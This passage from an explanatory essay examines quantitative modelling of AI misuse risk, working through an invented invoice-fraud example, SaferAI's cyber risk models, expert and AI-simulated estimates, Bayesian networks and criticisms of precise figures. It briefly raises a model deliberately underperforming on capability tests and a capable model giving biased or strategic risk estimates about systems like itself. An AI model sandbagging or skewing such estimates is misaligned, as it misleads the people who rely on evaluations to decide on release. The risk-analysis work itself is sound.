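This is awkward for dark speculation, which involves both writing detailed stories and estimating their probability. A bomb has practically no chance of going off on that corner in Atlanta at that minute. The detail helps insurers estimate the loss, but to estimate the frequency, somebody has to decide what wider class of events the story represents, such as radioactive car bombs in any large American city. Two underwriters who choose different classes could give very different frequencies even if they agree about everything else.

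A detailed story should sometimes change people's minds. A bookkeeper who reads how a fraudster could send a false phone number a month before the false bank details learns of a method she had not considered, and she is right to think fraud somewhat more likely. It is hard to separate this kind of learning from the effect of good writing.

Vivid stories can also lead people to overlook other dangers. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI developers to give conventional terrorism about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and to hire people who know the subject. Harford worries that AI may distract people from nuclear war and pandemics. Neither source shows that a particular story caused a risk to be neglected, but the developers' frameworks do concentrate on a short list of spectacular harms that doesn't include supplier fraud.

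### Taking the story apart

One way to counter the conjunction fallacy is to estimate the parts of a scenario separately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It then rates how likely more conflict between smaller powers is to increase each of these through several pathways, including AI-assisted planning and AI-enabled coordination. The planning pathway is rated "likely or probable" for two of the three and a "realistic possibility" for the other. The coordination pathway is rated a "realistic possibility" for all three, with low confidence.

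The breakdown lets a reader accept one rating and reject another. It also shows how modest changes combine. If attempts, success and severity each rose by 10%, expected harm would rise by about 33%. But the ratings describe how likely an increase is, not how large it would be.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* quantifies a similar breakdown using past cases and expert estimates. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper estimates that this increase amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic.

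Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty. Their agreement gives the estimate some support, but they had already seen it, and similar figures from a second group that hadn't would be more convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also arrived at about a fivefold increase, though for a different capability and a wider class of epidemics, which they estimated as a whole rather than step by step. Estimating step by step can also introduce error. As in an attack tree, the steps are not independent, so multiplying separate estimates can give too low a figure.

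Another answer is to have several people write scenarios independently and have someone else estimate the probabilities. Writers want their scenarios to be convincing, and an estimator who has spent weeks on the same scenario may start to want this too. Carpenter and colleagues recommend the separation for this reason among others. They also suggest working on several categories of risk in parallel, which should keep people from focusing only on one frightening scenario. Their support for the procedure is a mathematical model. Independent writers may also share blind spots, as teams that list hazards can.

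Scenario writers can also generate alternatives systematically. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies each class of crisis along three axes. For cyber crises, these are whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person has to approve the decisive action. Each axis has two ends, so there are eight versions of a cyber crisis. In one, thousands of petty criminals each approve what their model does. In another, a single developer's agents break into a company without anybody asking them to, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. A team using this scheme would have had to write that version even if it had only imagined criminals. Four classes of crisis give 32 versions, which is few enough to write out, but the scheme doesn't cover classes that nobody has listed.

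Little is known about how well these remedies work for AI, and forecasts of the worst risks are the hardest to check. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Catastrophes are too rare to check forecasts of them this way. For example, ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would do little to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

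Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get around this by having AI systems make the forecasts. They predict losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, they put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check those figures soon, but forecasts of the smaller losses should produce some results within a few years. How far a good record on billion-pound losses supports the forecasts of a billion deaths depends on whether similar pathways lead to both, since a forecaster could become very accurate about fraud and still know little about what stops people from making a virus.

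## Combining the evidence in quantitative risk models

Test scores, trials, incident records and expert opinions each describe part of a scenario, but none of them gives the expected loss. A quantitative risk model brings them together in one calculation. For misuse, it multiplies the familiar factors, with the chance of success now covering a whole chain of steps:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm per success.

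### The forged invoice in figures

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals in one country make 10,000 attempts a year to redirect a supplier's payment. One forged email in ten gets past the filter and convinces the bookkeeper. One convinced bookkeeper in five changes the account without ringing the supplier, and the banks let half of the resulting payments through. Each successful fraud costs $80,000. The expected loss is

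10,000 × (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50) × $80,000 = $8 million a year.

Now suppose that with a language model, the criminals make twice as many attempts and convince 15% of bookkeepers instead of 10%:

20,000 × (0.15 × 0.20 × 0.50) × $80,000 = $24 million.

If the banks then start checking new accounts and let only a quarter of the payments through, the loss is

20,000 × (0.15 × 0.20 × 0.25) × $80,000 = $12 million.

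Each figure would come from a different kind of evidence:

| Figure | Where an analyst might get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Incident records and mail providers | Many failed attempts leave no record |
| Email convinces the bookkeeper | A trial with and without the model | Volunteers may be warier than usual |
| She changes the account without ringing | Expert judgement or an exercise in real firms | Experts may share the same mistaken assumptions |
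| The bank makes the payment | Bank records | Banks rarely publish them |
| Loss per success | Police and insurance records | Embarrassed victims may not report it |

The formula multiplies these figures, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. An excellent trial of the first step therefore does little to improve the estimate if the number of attempts is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

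### Steps that improve together

The answer also depends on whether the steps improve together. Suppose that, for each of the first two steps, there is an even chance that a new language model doubles the probability of success and an even chance that it makes no difference. The two improvements could be independent, or they could occur together because the same skill at writing both convinces the bookkeeper and stops her from ringing the supplier.

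| Effect on expected loss | Steps independent | Steps move together |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 50% |
| Doubles | 50% | 0% |
| Quadruples | 25% | 50% |
| Average multiplier | 2.25 | 2.5 |

When the steps move together, the average barely changes, but the chance of a fourfold rise goes from 25% to 50%. The effect grows with the length of the chain. With five such steps, the chance that all of them double is about 3% if they are independent and still 50% if they move together. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore most underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

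An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, but Jackson and colleagues think most current risk models mistakenly treat such abilities as unrelated. One reason is that accounting for the relationships takes a lot of work. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45. If experts have to guess how strongly each pair is related, their guesses may add more uncertainty than they remove.

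Testing can also produce correlated errors. If testers fail to draw out a language model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimate for every step based on those tests will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* leaves this possibility out of its calculations, but predicts that it would outweigh every other factor if included.

### FAIR, an earlier model from cybersecurity

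Companies estimated cyber losses this way before language models became useful to attackers. The best-developed method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which divides risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is, and how much a successful attack costs. An analyst gives each factor a range instead of a single number and combines the ranges by computer simulation. The invoice calculation is close to a FAIR model, and its three steps represent the firm's vulnerability.

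According to Jackson and colleagues, some FAIR-style models treat their factors as independent or only weakly related. FAIR also has no input for an AI system's test score. An analyst could raise the vulnerability figure after a new AI model comes out, but the method does not specify by how much. The newer designs try to make the connection between test scores and risk estimates explicit.

### SaferAI's six steps

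SaferAI published its method and a set of cyber risk models in December 2025. The modellers first choose scenarios and divide each into factors. They then estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how each level of ability would change the factors, and combine the answers.

Quantitative risk models of cyberattacks can break down the probability of success by ATT&CK tactic, such as getting in or moving between computers. Experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic, assuming the attacker has succeeded at the one before. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since an attacker who has got that far is probably more skilled than average.

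Each baseline comes from past incidents, police and industry data, and case studies, much of this evidence dating from before attackers widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert then reviews it. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the modellers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasoning to match. They raised the chance that the attacker could run malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. He also leaned towards the original figures in the other two cases. The result is encouraging, but the modellers had warned him that some values might be false, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. An ordinary reviewer might also miss smaller errors.

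To measure what AI adds, SaferAI looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. It wanted tests that the best AI systems had not yet mastered and that could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

An expert then supposes that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. The expert estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group using that system is to get into a small firm's network, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. For one scenario, each expert had to give 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts,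 and nine agreed to take part in the two-round Delphi procedure.

### From ranges to a distribution of losses

The modellers turn each expert's answer into a curve that shows which values the expert considers more and less likely. For a probability they use a *Beta distribution*, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as losses, they use a variant called PERT, whose average is

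(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the ends of the curve for a fraud loss are $10,000 and $270,000 and its peak is $50,000, the average is $80,000. It lies above the most likely value because a few frauds cost far more than the rest. (The expert's own range may be narrower than the curve, so the modellers move the ends until the curve fits the expert's stated confidence.)

*Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the curves. Each round picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the expected loss. Many rounds give a distribution of expected losses. Using a single expert in each round preserves some of the correlation between factors, because an expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect the same of others.

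The distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of how losses will vary from year to year. If everyone agreed that the average was exactly $24 million, the distribution would shrink to a single point, but actual losses would still vary.

### What the nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. It covers both the AI systems of late 2025 and a hypothetical system that solves every task in the two benchmarks. The estimated risk is significantly higher for the hypothetical system than for the 2025 systems, and the experts are also less certain of their estimates in almost every scenario.

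The paper offers two explanations for the decreases in risk it found for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and the estimators also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. A narrower range can lower the estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the most likely fraud loss stays at $50,000, but the ends of the range move to $30,000 and $70,000. If the average falls from $80,000 to $50,000 as a result, AI would appear to reduce losses by more than a third only because the range is narrower.

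The paper also uses *Shapley values* to divide the increase in risk among the factors. Because the formula multiplies its factors, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invoice example, AI doubles the number of attempts and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, so the risk triples. The extra attempts account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the remaining 37%.

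In the cyber models, no factor was consistently the most important, and the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. This is somewhat surprising, because Claude saved the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign so much time. The estimators reasoned that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would risk attracting the police. That reasoning may hold for ordinary criminals but not for a state-backed group.

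Two pairs of scenarios were designed to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure sabotage pair, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but successful attacks rose less.

The phishing scenario had the largest increase but the weakest evidence from tests, because neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people. The estimators had to infer from hacking puzzles how well a system would write a phishing email to a bookkeeper. The increase may well be real, since language models clearly write good emails, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence for it.

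### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, including an experienced tester of company defences. In each role, the model analysed a benchmark task, proposed a range, criticised its own answer and settled on an estimate. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

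On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when modellers multiply the factors, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

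The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is less reassuring than agreement among independent experts, because all five roles were played by the same language model and are likely to share its mistakes. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions made clear that it could solve the easier ones too. The humans also gave some odd answers. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

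In further checks by SaferAI, the simulated experts could tell easy benchmark tasks from hard ones and changed their estimates sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the defences improved. Their reasoning also closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the answers are fairly coherent, but not that they are accurate.

Jackson and colleagues point out another problem with using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect decisions about models like itself, and its estimates could become biased or even strategic. This seems a smaller concern than lack of calibration for the 2025 estimators, but it would become more serious if developers used such estimates to decide whether to release their own models.

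### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. SaferAI uses one for each attack. Jackson and colleagues propose using one to answer the broader question of whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a level of risk at which a regulator or developer should act. They compare the two proposals in their workshop paper.

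The two uncertain steps in the invoice fraud show how such a network could work. The analyst adds an event called "the model is highly persuasive", with arrows to both steps. If the event is true, both steps double, and if it is false, neither does. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 50%. The model then passes a persuasion test that a highly persuasive model would pass 90% of the time and another model 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

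0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

One test result has changed the estimates for both steps, without anyone having to reconsider each separately. The expected loss was originally $8 million, and there is now a 75% chance that it is $32 million.

Suppose a regulator has promised to order an audit if there is more than a 50% chance that the expected loss exceeds $20 million. The chance is 75%, so the regulator would order the audit. The network can also include defences. If the banks introduce their new check, the loss in the worse case falls to $16 million, which is below the limit. If there is a 40% chance that they will introduce it, regardless of the model's abilities, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, and the regulator would not order an audit.

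Unlike most thresholds in developers' frameworks, a threshold of this kind depends on the harm and the defences as well as the AI system's ability. It also lets people argue about specific assumptions, such as whether 40% is too optimistic about the banks. However, a developer that wanted to avoid the audit could do so by raising that figure slightly, so somebody independent would have to check it.

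Networks get large quickly, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a cycle in which fraud losses lead banks to act, criminals change their methods in response, and new losses follow.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision. Their assessors place each scenario in one band for severity and another for likelihood. The bands are wide enough to span orders of magnitude. A table combines the two into one of ten risk levels, and the assessors bring the results together in a report card, with their assumptions and reasons. To estimate likelihood, they can use

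P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 gives a probability of 0.9%. An assessor who is unsure whether the last figure should be 0.02 or 0.04 may not need to decide, since both results could fall in the same band. Using bands suits harms for which nobody has good data, such as a loss of trust in messages from banks. SaferAI does not claim that its own method applies to such diffuse harms.

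Wide bands also hide important changes. The invoice fraud might stay in the same band whether it cost $8 million or $24 million, so the assessment would not show how much the language model added to the losses or how much the banks' check saved. A hundred scenarios with small losses could each get a low rating yet together do more damage than a single alarming one. Bands are therefore better for choosing which scenarios to analyse more closely than for deciding how much to spend on a particular safeguard.

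### When the evidence conflicts

An AI system may do very well on tests while records show only modest harm. This could be because criminals are slow to adopt it, the records are incomplete, an untested bottleneck limits the harm, or the tests poorly measure the ability that matters.

In SaferAI's method, recorded harm determines the baseline, and test scores affect the total through experts' estimates of what AI adds. The calculation does not correct itself if losses stay flat after the estimates have predicted a sharp rise, so someone has to start a review and decide which factor was wrong. The modellers sensibly say that a predicted tenfold increase with no visible effect would be strong evidence against the risk model and should lead to such a review.

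A Bayesian network can include the absence of expected harm as evidence. Suppose an analyst is 75% sure that a new model has caused frauds to quadruple, but reported losses have not risen. How much the analyst should lower that estimate depends on the quality of the reporting. If frauds had not increased, losses would look flat 90% of the time. With poor records, which would miss a fourfold rise 40% of the time, the probability that frauds have quadrupled falls from 75% to 57%. With good records, which would miss it only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 14%. Flat losses are therefore much stronger evidence that the test was misleading when the records are good.

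When tests and records conflict, assessors who use bands have to resolve the conflict by judgement. They could choose a band wide enough to fit both, and write down why the two differ. If they record only the band, a later reader will not be able to tell whether the evidence agreed or the band was a compromise.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the total loss but both show that checking new accounts saves more money than training bookkeepers, which may be all a bank needs to know. Weather forecasters combine models in a similar way and give more weight to those that have performed well. They can check their forecasts against actual weather within days, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Agreement between risk models that use the same benchmarks and experts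 would also be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Precise figures from weak evidence

People can mistake a guess for a measurement when it is the result of a calculation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It argues that people tend to trust numbers because they usually come from a grounded method, but that these estimates do not come from "a validated model or method". It supports quantified forecasting in general, so the objection does not apply to every risk model. But SaferAI's cyber models have not been validated against actual losses either, and readers might trust their figures simply because they are numbers.

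An essay in the Breakthrough Journal raises a related doubt about the assumptions and mathematics behind claims of catastrophe. Its writers have no special expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster. They cite a 2025 RAND study that rejected the idea that nuclear war could cause human extinction, because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could do so by secretly producing enough greenhouse gas. They ask why an AI system that could take over industry on that scale could not also build more warheads.

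This is a useful check for any set of scenarios, because an attacker who is assumed to overcome an obstacle in one scenario should be able to overcome it in the others, unless there is a reason for the difference. The essay's advice to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe is also close to what threat modellers recommend, so it is more an argument for careful threat modelling than for abandoning it.

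The arithmetic becomes especially unreliable when one factor is enormous. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems acceptable. With eight billion people at risk, a probability of one in a million gives 8,000 expected deaths, and one in 100 million gives 80. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those probabilities, yet the choice between them could determine the policy. Reporting only the expected deaths hides the probability, which is the factor that most needs defending. The article recommends examining capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

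SaferAI accepts much of the criticism about precision. It describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Its main defence is that a published number lets an expert identify which step is wrong, whereas people can agree that a risk is "significant" while meaning very different things. In aviation, the evidence is good enough to set a numerical limit. American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but no AI risk model could support a limit like that today.

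SaferAI's defence works best if people read the steps behind the estimate. A minister who sees only "$24 million" in a summary will not know that one of the five figures behind it was a guess. Reporting the range and the most uncertain factor alongside the total would help such readers.

### What the totals leave out

Nine scenarios cannot cover every cyberattack, and no scenario can list every route by which an attacker might succeed. Modellers can include a *leak term*, a small probability that the attacker succeeds by an unlisted route, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. Modellers can use a lower bound to show that a danger is serious or to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

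Rare, very large losses are another omission. Suppose that one successful fraud in 1,000 empties a large company's account and costs $80 million. This adds $80,000 to the average loss per fraud, doubling it. With 100 successful frauds a year, such a loss would happen about once in ten years, and an analyst with three years of records would probably not see one. SaferAI's experts estimate the average loss and how uncertain they are about it. The modellers acknowledge that this probably leads them to underestimate risks with rare, extreme losses, and they recommend modelling those separately.

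Some of their other assumptions push the totals up. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, because determined users can still get around safeguards or use altered open-weight models. If only 40% of attackers had that access, the added risk would be smaller. The total is a lower bound only if the risk from omitted scenarios exceeds any overestimates in the included ones, which nobody can show.

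### Defenders who never react

SaferAI's cyber models keep defences fixed while the attackers' AI improves. The modellers justify this partly by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of small firms, but banks would almost certainly respond if fraud losses tripled. In the invoice example, a model with fixed defences would give $24 million even if the likely result was $12 million.

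If a fraud becomes more profitable, more criminals will take it up, so the number of attempts depends on the chance of success. More attempts may in turn lower the chance of success, because the easiest victims run out or the police make the fraud a priority. SaferAI estimates the number of attempts and the chance of success separately and does not model the connection.

Modellers could add defenders' responses to a risk model and track the risk from month to month, or they could simulate attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. Either approach would need many more estimates. Frequently updating a simple risk model might work equally well, provided someone funds the updates.

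Modellers also have reason to ask experts directly how much they expect the country to lose to fraud next year. An experienced investigator would probably account for the banks' reaction and the supply of gullible victims without a formula. If experts agree on every step but reject the total, the modellers may have combined the steps incorrectly, and asking more questions about the steps will not correct that.

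Two investigators asked for a direct estimate might both say $15 million while imagining different attackers and defences. Their agreement would be partly accidental, and a bank couldn't use it to decide which safeguard to improve. Narrow questions about each step make it easier to find where people disagree. It seems best to ask both kinds of question and investigate any gap between the results. If the answers about the steps combine to give $24 million but the same experts directly estimate $15 million, they may be counting on a reaction that the risk model leaves out.

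### Checking a risk model against events

Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods. No such records exist for catastrophic AI risks, and, as Jackson and colleagues note, the purpose of the work is to prevent the events that would create them. Modellers can still check parts of a risk model, for example by varying each factor and seeing how much the total changes. If halving an estimate makes almost no difference, an error in it matters little. If slight adjustments to the figures keep changing the ranking of safeguards, the ranking is unreliable. These checks can show that a risk model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

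As a harder test, SaferAI hopes to predict the results of trials that compare attackers with and without AI, and to publish those predictions before the results are known. A trial could test the estimate for one step, such as getting into a network, but not the estimate of how many criminals would try.

One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that each attacker will carry out substantially more *double extortion* attacks once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench. In these attacks, the attacker locks a victim's files and also threatens to publish stolen copies. The modellers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, so the prediction can be tested.

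Even this test would be hard to interpret. Language models and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so a rise or fall in attacks could have other causes. The SaferAI cyber paper notes that Cl0p, a ransomware group known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without locking any files. If other groups do the same, double extortion could decline while AI makes ransomware groups more dangerous. Counting all extortion attacks would avoid this problem but make it harder to tell which step of the risk model was wrong.
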